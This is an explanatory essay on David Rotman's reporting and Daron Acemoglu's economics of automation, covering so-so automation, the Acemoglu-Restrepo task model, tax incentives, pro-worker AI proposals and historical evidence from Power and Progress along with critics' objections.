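# David Rotman on Daron Acemoglu: so-so automation, technology and power, and AI's effect on growth

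## Who Rotman and Acemoglu are, and the articles that connect them

David Rotman is a science and business journalist and the editor at large of *MIT Technology Review*, a magazine about emerging technologies owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Daron Acemoglu is an MIT economist who studies political institutions and automation, and he shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. Both men write about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects growth, jobs and wages, and both doubt that the gains will spread on their own. Three of Acemoglu's ideas matter most here: so-so automation, which displaces workers while raising productivity only slightly; the reading of history in *Power and Progress*, his 2023 book with Simon Johnson; and his 2024 forecast that AI would add little to productivity over ten years.

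### Two careers and one university

Rotman covered chemistry before he covered economics. He was managing senior editor at *Chemical Week*, a New York magazine, until he joined MIT Technology Review in January 1998 as a senior editor covering nanotechnology. An older staff biography, MIT Technology Review's *David Rotman*, lists his subjects as chemistry, biotechnology, materials science and environmental issues, but not economics. He was the magazine's editor from 2005 to 2018, in charge of both print and website. As editor at large he has more time to write, and the magazine's later profile of him lists the economic and social impacts of new technologies first.

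The change was gradual. On his author page from about 2020, Rotman places his interests at "the intersection of chemistry, materials science, energy, manufacturing, and economics". The articles listed there include "AI is reinventing the way we invent" (February 2019), "Should we tax robots? A debate" (June 2019) and "We're not prepared for the end of Moore's Law" (February 2020), which is about the slowdown in the long run of improvement in computer chips. He is not an economist and does not build models. He reads the research, talks to the people who do it, and argues his own position, so it's worth keeping his conclusions separate from theirs.

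Acemoglu was born in Istanbul, took a doctorate at the London School of Economics and has taught at MIT since 1993. He is an Institute Professor, the university's highest rank, which nine people held when Price (2023) interviewed him for *Daron Acemoglu*, in the Richmond Federal Reserve's magazine. He made his name with work on institutions, by which economists mean the rules that decide who may own property, who may vote, and whether courts bind the powerful. *Why Nations Fail* (2012), which he wrote with the political scientist James Robinson, attributes the difference between rich and poor countries largely to those rules. According to Axios' profile *Daron Acemoglu*, the two met when Robinson gave a lecture in London and Acemoglu, in the front row, kept questioning his assumptions. They went to dinner afterwards and then worked together for a decade.

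Acemoglu, Robinson and Johnson, who is also at MIT, shared the 2024 prize, according to Festival Economia's *Daron Acemoglu*. The committee awarded it for their research on institutions, not for work on robots or AI. The prize is therefore rather weak evidence for any particular claim about automation, even though it is good evidence of Acemoglu's standing. Journalists often conflate the two.

Still, the automation research grew out of similar concerns. Acemoglu had spent years asking who writes the rules of an economy, which tends to lead to the question of who chooses its machines. Price describes him as an enthusiast for economic growth who worries that the choices of policymakers and companies are steering the gains away from workers. In MIT News' interview *3Q*, Acemoglu urges readers to look to the past when they think about machine learning and robotics. *Power and Progress* does so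 at book length and asks, in the words of MIT News' *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023), whether AI's benefits will "be shared widely or feed inequality".

MIT owns MIT Technology Review and employs Acemoglu. In September 2019, after the university's Media Lab came under scrutiny for its links to Jeffrey Epstein, the magazine published a statement about its own relationship to MIT. It described itself as a not-for-profit company "wholly owned by MIT but editorially independent from it". Senior university officers made up most of its board, including the chair, and the board was responsible for financial oversight, governance and strategic advice. The magazine also received money from MIT's general budget in addition to its own revenue. Elsewhere, it describes its coverage as independent of any influence, "including our ownership by MIT", but also says that it draws its authority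 from the university.

These assurances come from the magazine itself, but there is no sign that anyone at MIT steered Rotman towards Acemoglu. Acemoglu's fame is enough to explain the interest. The connection more likely means only that a reporter at MIT hears a lot from MIT economists. Rotman also draws on David Autor, another labour economist there. A reader who finds the same view in several of these articles may want to check how many separate research groups support it.

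### The productivity puzzle

Digital technology has looked extraordinary since about 2005, with smartphones, cloud computing and then machine learning arriving within a few years of each other. Yet over much of the same period, productivity in the United States and other rich countries grew slowly and inequality stayed high. Output should have grown faster if the technology was as good as it looked, and wages should have risen across the board if everyone was benefiting.

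Economists had noticed something similar by 1987, when Robert Solow, also an MIT Institute Professor, remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s for roughly a decade, then fell back.

In his lecture slides *Automation and Work*, Acemoglu (2019) called the productivity figures "a bleak record" and said the labour market was worse. He compared growth in the US wage bill, the total that employers pay in wages, over the forty years from 1947 and the thirty years from 1987. Growth was weak in the later period, and he judged that demand for labour had been roughly stagnant since 2000. Wages had also become more unequal. Recent technology, Acemoglu wrote, "looks nothing like a tide lifting all boats". Slower wage growth at a time of new technology does not show that the technology caused it, because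 trade, weaker unions and changes in employers' power were also at work in those decades.

"Productivity" has two easily confused meanings in this debate. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. It rises when people get better tools, when they learn, or when a firm buys more machines for each worker. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. Economists often treat it as the contribution of new technology and methods, but because it is a remainder, it also includes measurement errors and much else.

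In the standard accounting, which goes back to Solow's work in the 1950s, the two are related like this:

growth of output per hour = TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour)

Suppose output per hour grows by 2 per cent in a year, capital per hour grows by 3 per cent, and a third of national income goes to the owners of capital. Extra capital then accounts for one percentage point of the growth in output per hour (a third of 3), and the other point is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). This calculation leaves out changes in workers' skills and relies on capital's earnings reflecting its contribution to output.

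Output per worker can rise while TFP stays the same. Take a bottling plant where ten workers fill 10,000 bottles a day. The owner installs a machine, keeps five of the workers, and still fills 10,000 bottles, so output per worker has doubled. But if the machine costs as much per day as the five lost wages, the plant is spending as much as before to fill the same number of bottles, and TFP has not changed. Acemoglu's self-checkout example, which MIT Economics' *Study* quotes, makes sense only with this distinction. He says the kiosks are "not going to change productivity all that much". Sales per clerk surely rise when there are fewer clerks, but the shop gets hardly any more for everything it pays for, machines included.

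Economists argue over differences in growth that sound tiny, a percentage point a year or less, because they compound. If a worker's output starts at $100,000 a year and grows at 1.5 per cent a year in one economy and 2.5 per cent in another, the gap between the two widens every year.

| Years | At 1.5 per cent a year | At 2.5 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 10 | $116,000 | $128,000 |
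| 30 | $156,000 | $210,000 |

The difference is noticeable after ten years. After thirty years, a single working life, the faster economy produces about a third more per worker. Output doubles in about 28 years at the higher rate and about 47 at the lower one. The extra output is a lot of money for pensions, hospitals and wages, but the arithmetic gives only an average. It doesn't show whether the worker or the owner of the machines gets the extra $54,000, and Rotman and Acemoglu are at least as interested in that question as in the growth rate.

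The cause of the slow growth is disputed. In his slides, Acemoglu rejects mismeasurement as a full explanation, and that seems right. The statistics must miss some benefits, since a free map or search engine adds little to measured output however useful it is. But free and badly measured goods are not new (broadcast television was free too), so mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if it had grown a lot around the time growth slowed.

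Robert Gordon, the economist whose 2016 work the slides cite for the productivity record, thinks digital inventions are less important than electricity, plumbing and the car were. Others ask for patience, because factories needed decades to reorganise themselves around the electric motor and firms may need years to do the same around software. This view is hard to test in the meantime. Acemoglu suspects that companies have put too much effort into replacing people and too little into making them more capable. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different advice. Governments can mostly wait if the problem is delay, while waiting makes things worse if the problem is the kind of technology that firms choose to build.

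That last possibility depends on a distinction between automation and augmentation. Automation means using machines or software for tasks that people did before, while augmentation means using technology to extend what workers can do instead of replacing them. A call centre automates a task when it lets software answer customers, and augments its staff when it gives them software to find the right answer faster. The same program might be used in either way.

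The line between augmentation and automation is less clear than the definitions suggest. If augmentation lets each call centre worker handle twice as many calls, and customers don't ring more often, the centre needs half the staff. Augmentation protects jobs only where lower costs increase demand, or where better tools let workers offer something customers couldn't get before. Anyone who recommends it as the humane alternative to automation, as Rotman does, should explain where that demand will come from.

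### Rotman's articles

Rotman was writing about these questions a decade before ChatGPT. The blog post *Robots and the Future of Jobs* (2015) lists the three parts of his series: "How Technology Is Destroying Jobs" (June 2013), "Technology and Inequality" (October 2014) and "Who Will Own the Robots?" (2015). The last of these opens in the laboratory of Hod Lipson, a roboticist who was then leaving Cornell for Columbia. Lipson had built an algorithm that worked out scientific laws from experimental data. The introduction describes a "jobs crisis" for which AI might be partly to blame, and raises the question of how to share the wealth that technology creates.

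The crisis has not aged well. Unemployment in the United States was down to about 5 per cent that summer and went on falling until the pandemic. The question about sharing wealth has lasted better, and it is the one that Rotman carried into his later articles:

- April 2022: "How to solve AI's inequality problem", on why digital technology had done so little for growth while inequality worsened.
- March 2023: "ChatGPT is about to revolutionize the economy", on who would benefit from the rush into generative AI.
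- January 2024: "People are worried that AI will take everyone's jobs", on the long history of fears that machines would end work.
- August 2024: "How to fine-tune AI for prosperity", on what it would take for AI to raise growth across the economy.
- December 2025: an exchange with Richard Waters of the *Financial Times* on AI and the economy.

All but the last of these articles came out before Acemoglu won the Nobel prize in October 2024, so Rotman's interest in the subject predates the prize. *ChatGPT is about to revolutionize the economy* appeared in March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, Rotman wrote that companies could see a clear chance to cash in, but that the likely effect on workers and on the economy as a whole was "far less obvious". The subtitle adds that "we need to decide what that looks like".

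That is close to the theme of *Power and Progress*, but a similar conclusion doesn't prove influence, as the January 2024 article illustrates. Rotman starts it with a 1938 essay by Karl Compton, a physicist who was then president of MIT. Compton argued that for industry as a whole "technological unemployment is a myth", because inventions create new industries and lower the cost of goods until far more people can buy them. But he granted that the loss could be very serious for particular people, such as those in a town whose mill has closed. Rotman thinks Compton was right on both points. For more recent evidence, he cites Autor and his collaborators, who calculated that 60 per cent of employment in 2018 was in types of job that did not exist before 1940.

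Rotman then turns to Elon Musk, who had told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that a time would come when "no job is needed". Rotman calls such talk a distraction and finds no convincing evidence for it, according to the summary in Best of AI's *People are worried that AI will take everyone's jobs* (2024). He wants AI companies to answer for what happens to workers during the change, and to put the public's interest before quick profits. Autor's figure supports only part of this argument, because it shows that new kinds of work have appeared on a very large scale over eight decades, but not that they will appear fast enough this time or in the places that lose the old ones. Compton's mill town shows that the national total can look healthy while such places do not.

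## The theory of so-so automation

A new machine can leave workers richer, as Compton expected for industry as a whole, or poorer, as in the town whose mill has closed. Acemoglu explains the difference with a model he developed with Pascual Restrepo, an economist then at Boston University and now at Yale. In the model, the effect on workers depends a lot on how much better the machine is than the person it replaces. A mediocre machine is worse for workers than an excellent one, at least while people still do a large part of the work.

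### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo analyse production as a set of tasks, whereas in textbook models new technology often makes every worker, or every machine, a bit more productive. A supermarket, for example, has to unload lorries, fill shelves, take payment and deal with complaints, and it gives each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. Automation happens when a machine becomes able to do a task that only people could do before.

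When a firm automates a task, the people who did it lose that work, and demand for their labour falls. This is the displacement effect. But production also gets cheaper, since otherwise the firm would have kept its workers. Customers buy more of the product, or spend what they save on something else, and the extra output needs people for the tasks that machines still can't do. This rise in demand for labour is the productivity effect.

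New tasks can also make up for lost ones. After cash machines took over handing out banknotes, bank tellers spent more of their time on loans and other complicated services. Autor's figure on jobs that did not exist in 1940 indicates how much this has mattered in the long run. The model does not guarantee that new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, and Acemoglu and Restrepo think that new tasks have not kept up in recent decades.

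In the simplest version, each task takes up a fixed share of total spending. Labour's share of the tasks is then also its share of income:

total wages = labour's share of tasks × output

Automation lowers labour's share and raises output. The rise in output depends on how many tasks change hands and how much cheaper the machine is:

rise in log output = share of tasks automated × log (labour cost ÷ machine cost)

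Both costs are for the same amount of the same task, and the logarithm is natural. Suppose people do 60 per cent of tasks and machines then take over 5 percentage points, leaving people with 55 per cent. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates, and hold the relative cost of labour and machines fixed.

| | Before | Machine 10 per cent cheaper | Machine at a tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
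| Labour's share of tasks | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| Output | 100 | 100.5 | 112.2 |
| Total wages | 60 | 55.3 | 61.7 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 45.2 | 50.5 |

Total wages fall by about 8 per cent with the barely cheaper machine and rise by about 3 per cent with the far cheaper one. Workers lose the same tasks in both cases, but the far cheaper machine saves more money, so output grows more and creates more demand for the tasks people keep. Total wages would stay the same if the machine did the work for about 18 per cent of what labour costs.

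However, a firm will buy the machine even if it is only slightly cheaper. Machines that are anywhere from slightly to about 80 per cent cheaper therefore save the firm money while workers as a group lose. So-so automation is at the low end of that range, where the savings are small. Acemoglu and Johnson use "productivity bandwagon" for the belief that technical progress raises wages automatically. In this example, the belief holds only for machines that are more than about 80 per cent cheaper.

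In a real economy, falling demand for labour would push wages down, making people cheaper relative to machines and slowing automation. The model also covers only total wages, so it doesn't show whether fewer people have jobs or the same number earn less.

The usual examples, which MIT Sloan repeats, are self-checkout kiosks and automated telephone customer service. Dizikes (2023), in *New book asks whether the benefits of AI will be shared widely*, points out that customers at a kiosk do the scanning that cashiers used to do. Much of the labour has moved from the shop's paid staff to the public, whose time isn't recorded in anyone's accounts. An automated phone line can be worse. If a caller spends five minutes in a menu and still needs a person, the whole process has become less efficient. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) in June that automation raises productivity only if machines do tasks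 significantly more cheaply or better than people. The cost of fitting a machine into the business can cancel out a small advantage.

A shop that keeps its kiosks for years presumably saves money with them, but this shows only that kiosks are cheaper than cashiers. The theory depends on how large the saving is, so a technology can stop being so-so if the saving grows enough. A phone line on which a language model settles the problem in a minute is much closer to the right-hand column than the touch-tone menus of ten years ago.

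### What happened to wages

The model predicts that when a group of workers loses more tasks to machines than other groups do, its wages fall behind theirs. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this for the US between 1980 and 2016 in a 2022 *Econometrica* study. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the US, and compared the change in each group's wages with the tasks it had lost.

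Nobody keeps a record of lost tasks, so they had to estimate them. Their measure, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Supplement to “Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality”*, set out in full, multiplies three things for each industry and adds up the results:

- the share of the group's wages that came from the industry
- how heavily the group specialised in the industry's routine jobs, compared with the average worker there
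- the percentage fall in labour's share of the industry's income

In an invented example, a group earned half its wages in car making and was one and a half times as concentrated in routine jobs as other car workers. If labour's share of the industry's income fell by 20 per cent, car making would add 15 percentage points (0.5 × 1.5 × 20) to the group's measured task displacement. This shows why a middle-aged man without a degree who works in manufacturing scores high on the measure and a graduate who works in a hospital scores low.

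Task displacement accounted for roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the US wage structure over the period. The relationship held when Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for market power, the decline of unions and other kinds of investment. They also found that large changes in relative wages could accompany modest productivity gains, the combination that so-so automation would produce.

This is strong evidence that something harmed routine workers in particular industries, and somewhat weaker evidence that automation was the cause. Labour's share of an industry's income can also fall because firms move work abroad or raise their prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of the fall associated with automation. This helps, but the evidence is still observational, drawn from four decades of history.

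The percentage is also easy to misread because it describes only differences in pay between groups, not inequality within a group or the fortunes of the very rich. Comparing groups also can't show what automation did to everyone's wages at once. Displaced factory workers, for instance, look for jobs in warehouses and shops and push down pay there too. In a later review of the task framework, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo accept that simple comparisons ignore such effects and explain how to estimate them with a fuller model, though the results then depend more on the model's assumptions. The data stop in 2016, so they cover industrial robots and older software but not generative AI.

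### Why firms might automate too much

So-so automation is not necessarily a mistake. In the middle column of the table, output still rises, though only by half a per cent, and a government could in principle tax the winners to compensate the workers. To argue that firms automate too much, Acemoglu needs to explain why they would install machines that are not worth their cost to society.

His best-known reason is tax. A US firm pays payroll taxes on top of the wage when it hires someone, but it can deduct the cost of equipment or software, often quickly. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *To Protect Good Jobs, End Tax Breaks for Job-Killing Technology*, a 2020 paper by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo put the tax on capital at around 5 per cent in recent years and the tax on labour at around 25 per cent. Boston University's *We Are Paying for Robots to Take Our Jobs* gives 25.5 to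 33.5 per cent for labour. In July 2025, Congress made the immediate write-off of equipment permanent, which probably kept the gap wide.

Suppose a task costs $100 with a worker and $110 with a machine, before tax. If tax adds 25 per cent to the cost of the worker and 5 per cent to the cost of the machine, the firm would pay $125 for the worker and $115.50 for the machine. It automates and saves $9.50, although the machine uses $10 more in real resources. In the formula above, labour costs less than the machine before tax, so the logarithm is negative and output falls. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this excessive automation.

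Besides tax, MIT Sloan mentions two other possible causes. Companies may be so focused on automation that they overlook other options, and research may be biased towards whatever seems new or important. Both are harder to measure than a tax rate, and economists who think companies are good at spotting profits will doubt them.

The tax argument has critics as well, including Watson, who wrote *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours low taxes on investment. The standard case for taxing capital lightly is that workers with more and better equipment produce more and so earn more. Acemoglu and Restrepo can reply that they don't want less capital overall, and that a government could close the gap between taxes on labour and capital by cutting payroll taxes. But that would greatly reduce revenue, and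 the most obvious way to replace it is to tax capital more. Acemoglu and Restrepo make a stronger case that the gap should be closed than they do for any particular way of closing it.

Another critic, in an essay at American Compass, objects to worrying about labour-saving machines at all, and compares a lift in which passengers press the button with one that has an operator and better-designed buttons. The self-service lift is obviously more productive. This is consistent with the theory, because a button costs next to nothing compared with an operator's wages, so the lift belongs in the right-hand column. The example counts only against the view that augmentation is always better than automation, which the task model doesn't imply.

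Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, raise the more difficult objection that automating one person's task can augment somebody else. Satellite navigation, for example, automated the skill that London taxi drivers spend years acquiring, which let thousands of people who had never memorised a street map drive passengers for a living. The established drivers lost and the newcomers gained, so inequality may well have fallen. In their view, a technology's effect on inequality depends more on whose tasks it takes over than on whether it automates anything. The 2022 wage study is compatible with this, since it is about which workers' tasks were automated. But if the Toronto economists are right, telling engineers in general to build less automation would sometimes protect better-paid workers.

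### Rotman and the Turing Trap

Rotman's *How to solve AI's inequality problem* appeared in April 2022, a few months before the final version of the wage study. In it, he took up the "troubling puzzle" of slow growth and worsening inequality. He wrote that some leading economists were looking more closely at how people invent and deploy AI, and at how to make better choices. He began with one of them, Erik Brynjolfsson, director of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab.

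Brynjolfsson (2022) had just published the essay "The Turing Trap". The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if it imitates a person well enough to fool a judge. Brynjolfsson thinks that researchers have pursued this goal ever since and that it is the wrong one. As machines become better substitutes for people, workers lose economic and then political bargaining power, and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. The trap is that once they have lost both kinds of power, they cannot regain either. If machines instead extend what people can do, people remain indispensable and can insist on a share of the proceeds.

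Brynjolfsson also argues that imitation limits growth. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but they would still have had only clay pots and carts, with no vaccines or aircraft. Most of the increase in living standards since then has come from things that no ancient worker could have made.

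Rotman reports that Brynjolfsson called the emphasis on automation over augmentation the "single biggest explanation" for the rise of billionaires at a time when many Americans' real wages had fallen. Brynjolfsson made this bold assertion in an essay, and the wage study can't support it, because average wages by group don't measure billionaires' wealth, most of which is in company shares.

Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu recommend much the same thing, but they worry about different machines. Brynjolfsson's trap arises when machines become very good at imitating people, while so-so automation is a problem because the machines are not good enough. The task model allows for both problems, since excellent machines are good for workers when they take over a few tasks but may be very bad for them when they take over nearly all. If the machine in the earlier example, at a tenth of the cost of labour,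 took over all but 10 per cent of tasks, output would more than triple, but total wages would fall by almost half because labour's share of output would be so small. This is only a rough indication, because relative costs would not really stay fixed through a change that big.

Acemoglu's idea seems to fit Rotman's puzzle better. Machines that barely save money would explain both weak growth and falling relative wages for the people they replaced. Brynjolfsson has to attribute the weak growth to inventions that nobody made, which is plausible but even harder to test. Brynjolfsson's worry may matter more in the future, since the problem he describes gets worse as AI improves.

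The two men's views have grown closer since. In August 2026, Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that he was pleased to see Brynjolfsson increasingly calling for AI that complements people, which had "been my bugbear for almost two decades". He also called Brynjolfsson the main scholar showing the potential job losses from AI.

### Pro-worker AI

Acemoglu's own proposals have become more specific, and in one respect they have moved away from the simple choice between automation and augmentation. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of technical change, with examples added here:

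- Labour-augmenting technology makes people faster at what they already do, like a better search tool for a call centre.
- Capital-augmenting technology improves existing machines, like a faster server.
- Automating technology takes over tasks from people.
- Expertise-levelling technology lets novices do what only experts could, like satellite navigation for drivers.
- New task-creating technology gives people work that did not exist before.

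They regard only the last as unambiguously good for workers. The search tool may reduce the number of people the call centre needs, and navigation devalues the taxi driver's training. So Rotman's broad sense of augmentation includes some technologies that Acemoglu and his co-authors would no longer recommend without reservation. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) contrasts telephone switchboard operators, whose work disappeared, with an editor who checks many more articles now that they are online. The editor's case is also not clearly good for workers by the stricter standard.

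The paper attributes a shortage of pro-worker AI to the incentives of companies and developers, path dependence (early choices make it hard to change course later) and an ideology that favours automation. It discusses nine policy directions, including investment in health care and education, tax reform, antitrust enforcement and property rights for workers over their expertise.

Gans, one of the Toronto critics, writes in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that he shares the wish for more equal outcomes but doesn't know what pro-worker AI is, and doubts that anyone could learn it from the paper he is criticizing. He has a point, because whether a tool creates new tasks depends on what employers do with it, often years later, but an official handing out subsidies has to decide beforehand.

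Acemoglu returned to the subject in two essays in July 2026. *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* (Acemoglu, 2026), in The Atlantic, argues that forty years of digital technology increased inequality and polarised the labour market, and that AI can avoid doing the same only if companies turn from excessive automation to pro-worker uses. The other essay, written for a new journal called *The Humanist Review of AI*, is available in Chinese in Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). There he argues that forcing AI to imitate human intelligence is a mistake because the two are so different, nearly the same argument as "The Turing Trap". His example of a better use is software that predicts which students will struggle with a lesson, so that the teacher can help them.

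He also explains why he doesn't expect the industry to change course on its own. The large technology companies already make their money from software and advertising, and they dominate their markets enough to keep newcomers out. Their leaders are attached to the idea of superhuman machines and tend to underrate human skill. Huxiu lists four remedies: equal tax rates on labour and capital, public money for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising, and a market in which experts can sell high-quality data. Gans's objection has little force against equal tax rates and a data market, because neither requires anyone to decide in advance which AI is pro-worker. It is a much bigger problem for the demonstration projects, because somebody has to choose them.

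## The historical case that technology's direction is a choice

Demonstration projects, like most of Acemoglu's other proposals, make sense only if somebody can change what technology companies build. His evidence that this is possible comes largely from history. In *Power and Progress*, he and Johnson review a thousand years in which new machines sometimes made most people better off and sometimes enriched a small elite. They attribute the difference mainly to the choices of whoever had power at the time.

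### Two conditions

The book mainly argues against the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that wages rise with productivity. In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) consider this belief at odds with the historical record. (In a lecture covered by MIT News' *Who will benefit from AI?*, Acemoglu instead used the phrase for the outcome itself, wages rising with productivity.) In their view, wages follow productivity only when two conditions hold.

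One is that technology increases the demand for workers. That demand depends on how much output one more worker would add, which economists call the marginal productivity of labour. Imagine a spinning mill where a single attendant minds machines that make a tonne of yarn a day. Output per worker is high, but if a second attendant would add nothing, the owner has no reason to hire one or offer higher wages. A technology that creates new tasks for people makes it worthwhile to hire more of them.

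The other condition is that workers have enough power to claim a share. Employers may pay much less than a worker is worth to them if the worker can't easily leave, organise or vote. Social norms matter too. A month before the book came out, Acemoglu told Zickuhr in the interview *In Conversation with Daron Acemoglu* that few Americans now object when a chief executive takes a $10 million bonus while laying people off, and that such a bonus would not have been acceptable in 1950.

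Power also affects which machines exist, because those who have it decide what to build. Acemoglu and Johnson count persuasion as a form of power. One of their examples is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French diplomat who talked politicians and investors into the Suez Canal and then into a disastrous attempt to build one in Panama. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that people who stand to gain from a technology present it as good for everyone, and often believe it.

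The economics blogger Noah Smith objects to this in Noahpinion's *Book review*. Acemoglu and Johnson write that if two people want the same loaf, "power determines who will get it", and Smith replies that if power is defined so broadly that it explains every outcome, it explains nothing. He also can't see why winning an argument in a free society belongs in the same category as slavery. I think most readers would agree that the definition is too loose to test, but the historical cases mostly concern land, law and unions, where it is fairly clear who had power.

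### Lords, looms and unions

English farming improved a good deal between 1100 and 1300, with windmills, horseshoes and new crop rotations. Yet peasants had no net increase in wealth over those two centuries, according to MIT News, and life expectancy stayed around 25. Much of the surplus went into buildings like Canterbury Cathedral. Peasants had no say over the new technology. Lords held most of the land, and many could make their tenants work for them and pay to use the lord's mill. When a cleric at Bury St Edmunds put up his own windmill in 1191, the abbot was so furious that the cleric took it down.

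Acemoglu told Zickuhr that medieval peasants did gain in periods when power shifted away from landlords and the church. The obvious candidate is the century after the Black Death, which killed at least a third of the population. But the plague also made labourers scarce, which raises wages regardless of who holds power. England's population had at least doubled in the two centuries before 1300, leaving less land for each family, so peasants might have stayed poor even under kinder lords.

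The early textile factories are a better parallel to modern automation. Mechanical spinning first destroyed the work of women who spun at home, but cheap yarn increased the demand for handloom weavers, who did well until power looms replaced them too. In a 2024 paper discussed in Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), Acemoglu and Johnson estimated that handloom weavers' real wages fell by 25 per cent or more, and the weavers had no growing trade to move into. Acemoglu said in the MIT News lecture that working hours in the new industrial economy rose by 20 per cent, while real earnings at first did not rise.

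Workers could do little about it. Hardly any could vote, Parliament banned trade unions until 1824, and in 1812 it made breaking knitting frames a capital crime. The economist David Ricardo had expected machinery to benefit everyone, but in 1821, after two years in the House of Commons, he wrote that it was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers". Acemoglu and Johnson think his seat in Parliament let him see what was happening in the cotton industry.

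Wages eventually rose. Railways, steamships and the telegraph created new kinds of work, while unions became legal, more people got the vote and cities got clean water. Acemoglu told Zickuhr that the improvement came from political struggle and a change in the technology. Optimists regard the bad decades as temporary hardship in a change that was always going to help everyone, but he said eighty or ninety years is too long to call a transition.

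Mass production is the case that eventually turned out well for workers. Electricity let manufacturers reorganise their factories, which created jobs in welding, punching and machine operation, and for engineers, clerks and sales staff. Gans points out in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* that the first four decades of the twentieth century were still hardly great for workers, and that the gains spread widely only after the Second World War. Over the next three decades, income per head grew by more than 2 per cent a year in over a dozen countries, and inequality fell in most of them. Factories were also automating quickly in those decades, but new tasks appeared alongside the machines, and strong unions bargained over both.

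Acemoglu's best American example is the West Coast dockworkers' union, which accepted shipping containers and cranes in return for a say in how work was reorganised. He credits the deal with higher wages and more employment in the early years. Containers reduced dock employment in the longer run, so the example is more convincing for pay than for jobs. He also cites the United Auto Workers, who at times got General Motors to retrain workers for new kinds of jobs as it automated. In his account, technology shifted towards automation after about 1980, while workers lost bargaining power.

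### From looms to language models

Acemoglu and Johnson fear that AI is following the path of the power loom, since so much research aims to imitate people. They would prefer "machine usefulness", in which engineers judge a machine by how much it helps people. The idea goes back to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, and Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. One example in the book is software for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, which improves accuracy most when it picks out the difficult cases and passes them to an ophthalmologist.

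AI can also weaken workers' bargaining position directly. An employer who sees everything staff do relies less on their goodwill, and Acemoglu told Zickuhr that firms that closely monitor workers can pay them slightly less. He compares this to so-so automation because the firm gains a little and the workers lose a lot.

Acemoglu still recommends some of the book's remedies, such as equal taxes on labour and capital and a tax on digital advertising. Others are public support for more varied research, breaking up the largest technology companies, giving internet users ownership of their data, and repealing Section 230, the US law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Repealing Section 230 might reduce misinformation, but it would hardly affect whether a hospital buys software to replace its clerks. Of his proposals, sector-wide collective bargaining, which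 he suggested to Zickuhr, would do the most for workers' power. One union might then cover all the coffee chains instead of a single Starbucks. Jacobin is sympathetic to Acemoglu but finds his proposals too vague.

Avi Goldfarb, one of the Toronto economists, says in slides published by Microsoft (2024) that Brynjolfsson, Acemoglu and Johnson seem to want to change the aims of the whole research field, on the hypothesis that different technical goals would steer the economy away from job losses and inequality. Much of the argument here depends on that hypothesis, and disliking the present goals is not enough to support it.

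### What the cases can establish

The case of the handloom weavers is enough to refute the claim that technical progress always raises wages within a working lifetime. Showing from the same history why some periods went better than others is much harder. The table simplifies Acemoglu and Johnson's reading.

| Period | Demand for workers from new technology | Workers' power | Gains for workers |
|---|---|---|---|
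| England, 1100–1300 | Weak | Very weak | None |
| British textiles, to about 1840 | Strong for weavers, then weak | Weak | Few |
| Rich countries, 1945–75 | Strong | Strong | Large |
| United States since 1980 | Weaker | Weaker | Uneven |

Demand for labour and workers' power mostly rise and fall together in these cases, so the cases can't show how much each matters. China helps separate them. Noahpinion notes that Chinese garment workers used descendants of the British textile machines while their wages soared. China bans independent unions, so growing demand for labour was apparently enough without much organised power. This supports Acemoglu and Johnson's view that a machine has no fixed effect on wages, but it is some evidence against their view that workers need power to benefit.

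Smith also has a simpler explanation for why workers gained little from the early factories. He cites the economic historian Crafts, who calculated that British real wages rose by about 12 per cent between 1770 and 1820 and output per worker by about 16 per cent. If Crafts is right, the main reason is that there was little to gain. Profits did take a growing share of income, but more at the expense of landowners than of workers. An average can hide the ruin of the weavers, and slow productivity growth alongside displaced workers is what so-so automation would produce. Still, the figures make it harder to argue that the period brought great gains that factory owners kept for themselves.

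Acemoglu and Johnson's reasoning may also be circular. They class the telegraph as a creator of tasks, though it replaced messengers, and modern information technology mostly as automation, though it created web designers and app developers. Smith suspects that they infer the type of technology from what happened to wages. To avoid this, someone would have to count the tasks each technology created and destroyed before looking at wages, which would be very laborious for the nineteenth century.

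His most damaging objection is that he can't find one case in the book where a government or union pushed a company to choose a different technology for the sake of workers. The unions of the 1960s demanded training for machines that already existed. Acemoglu's dockworkers don't fully answer the objection either, because their union changed how employers used the container but didn't help invent it. Such changes are still valuable, because much of a technology's effect on workers depends on how employers use it.

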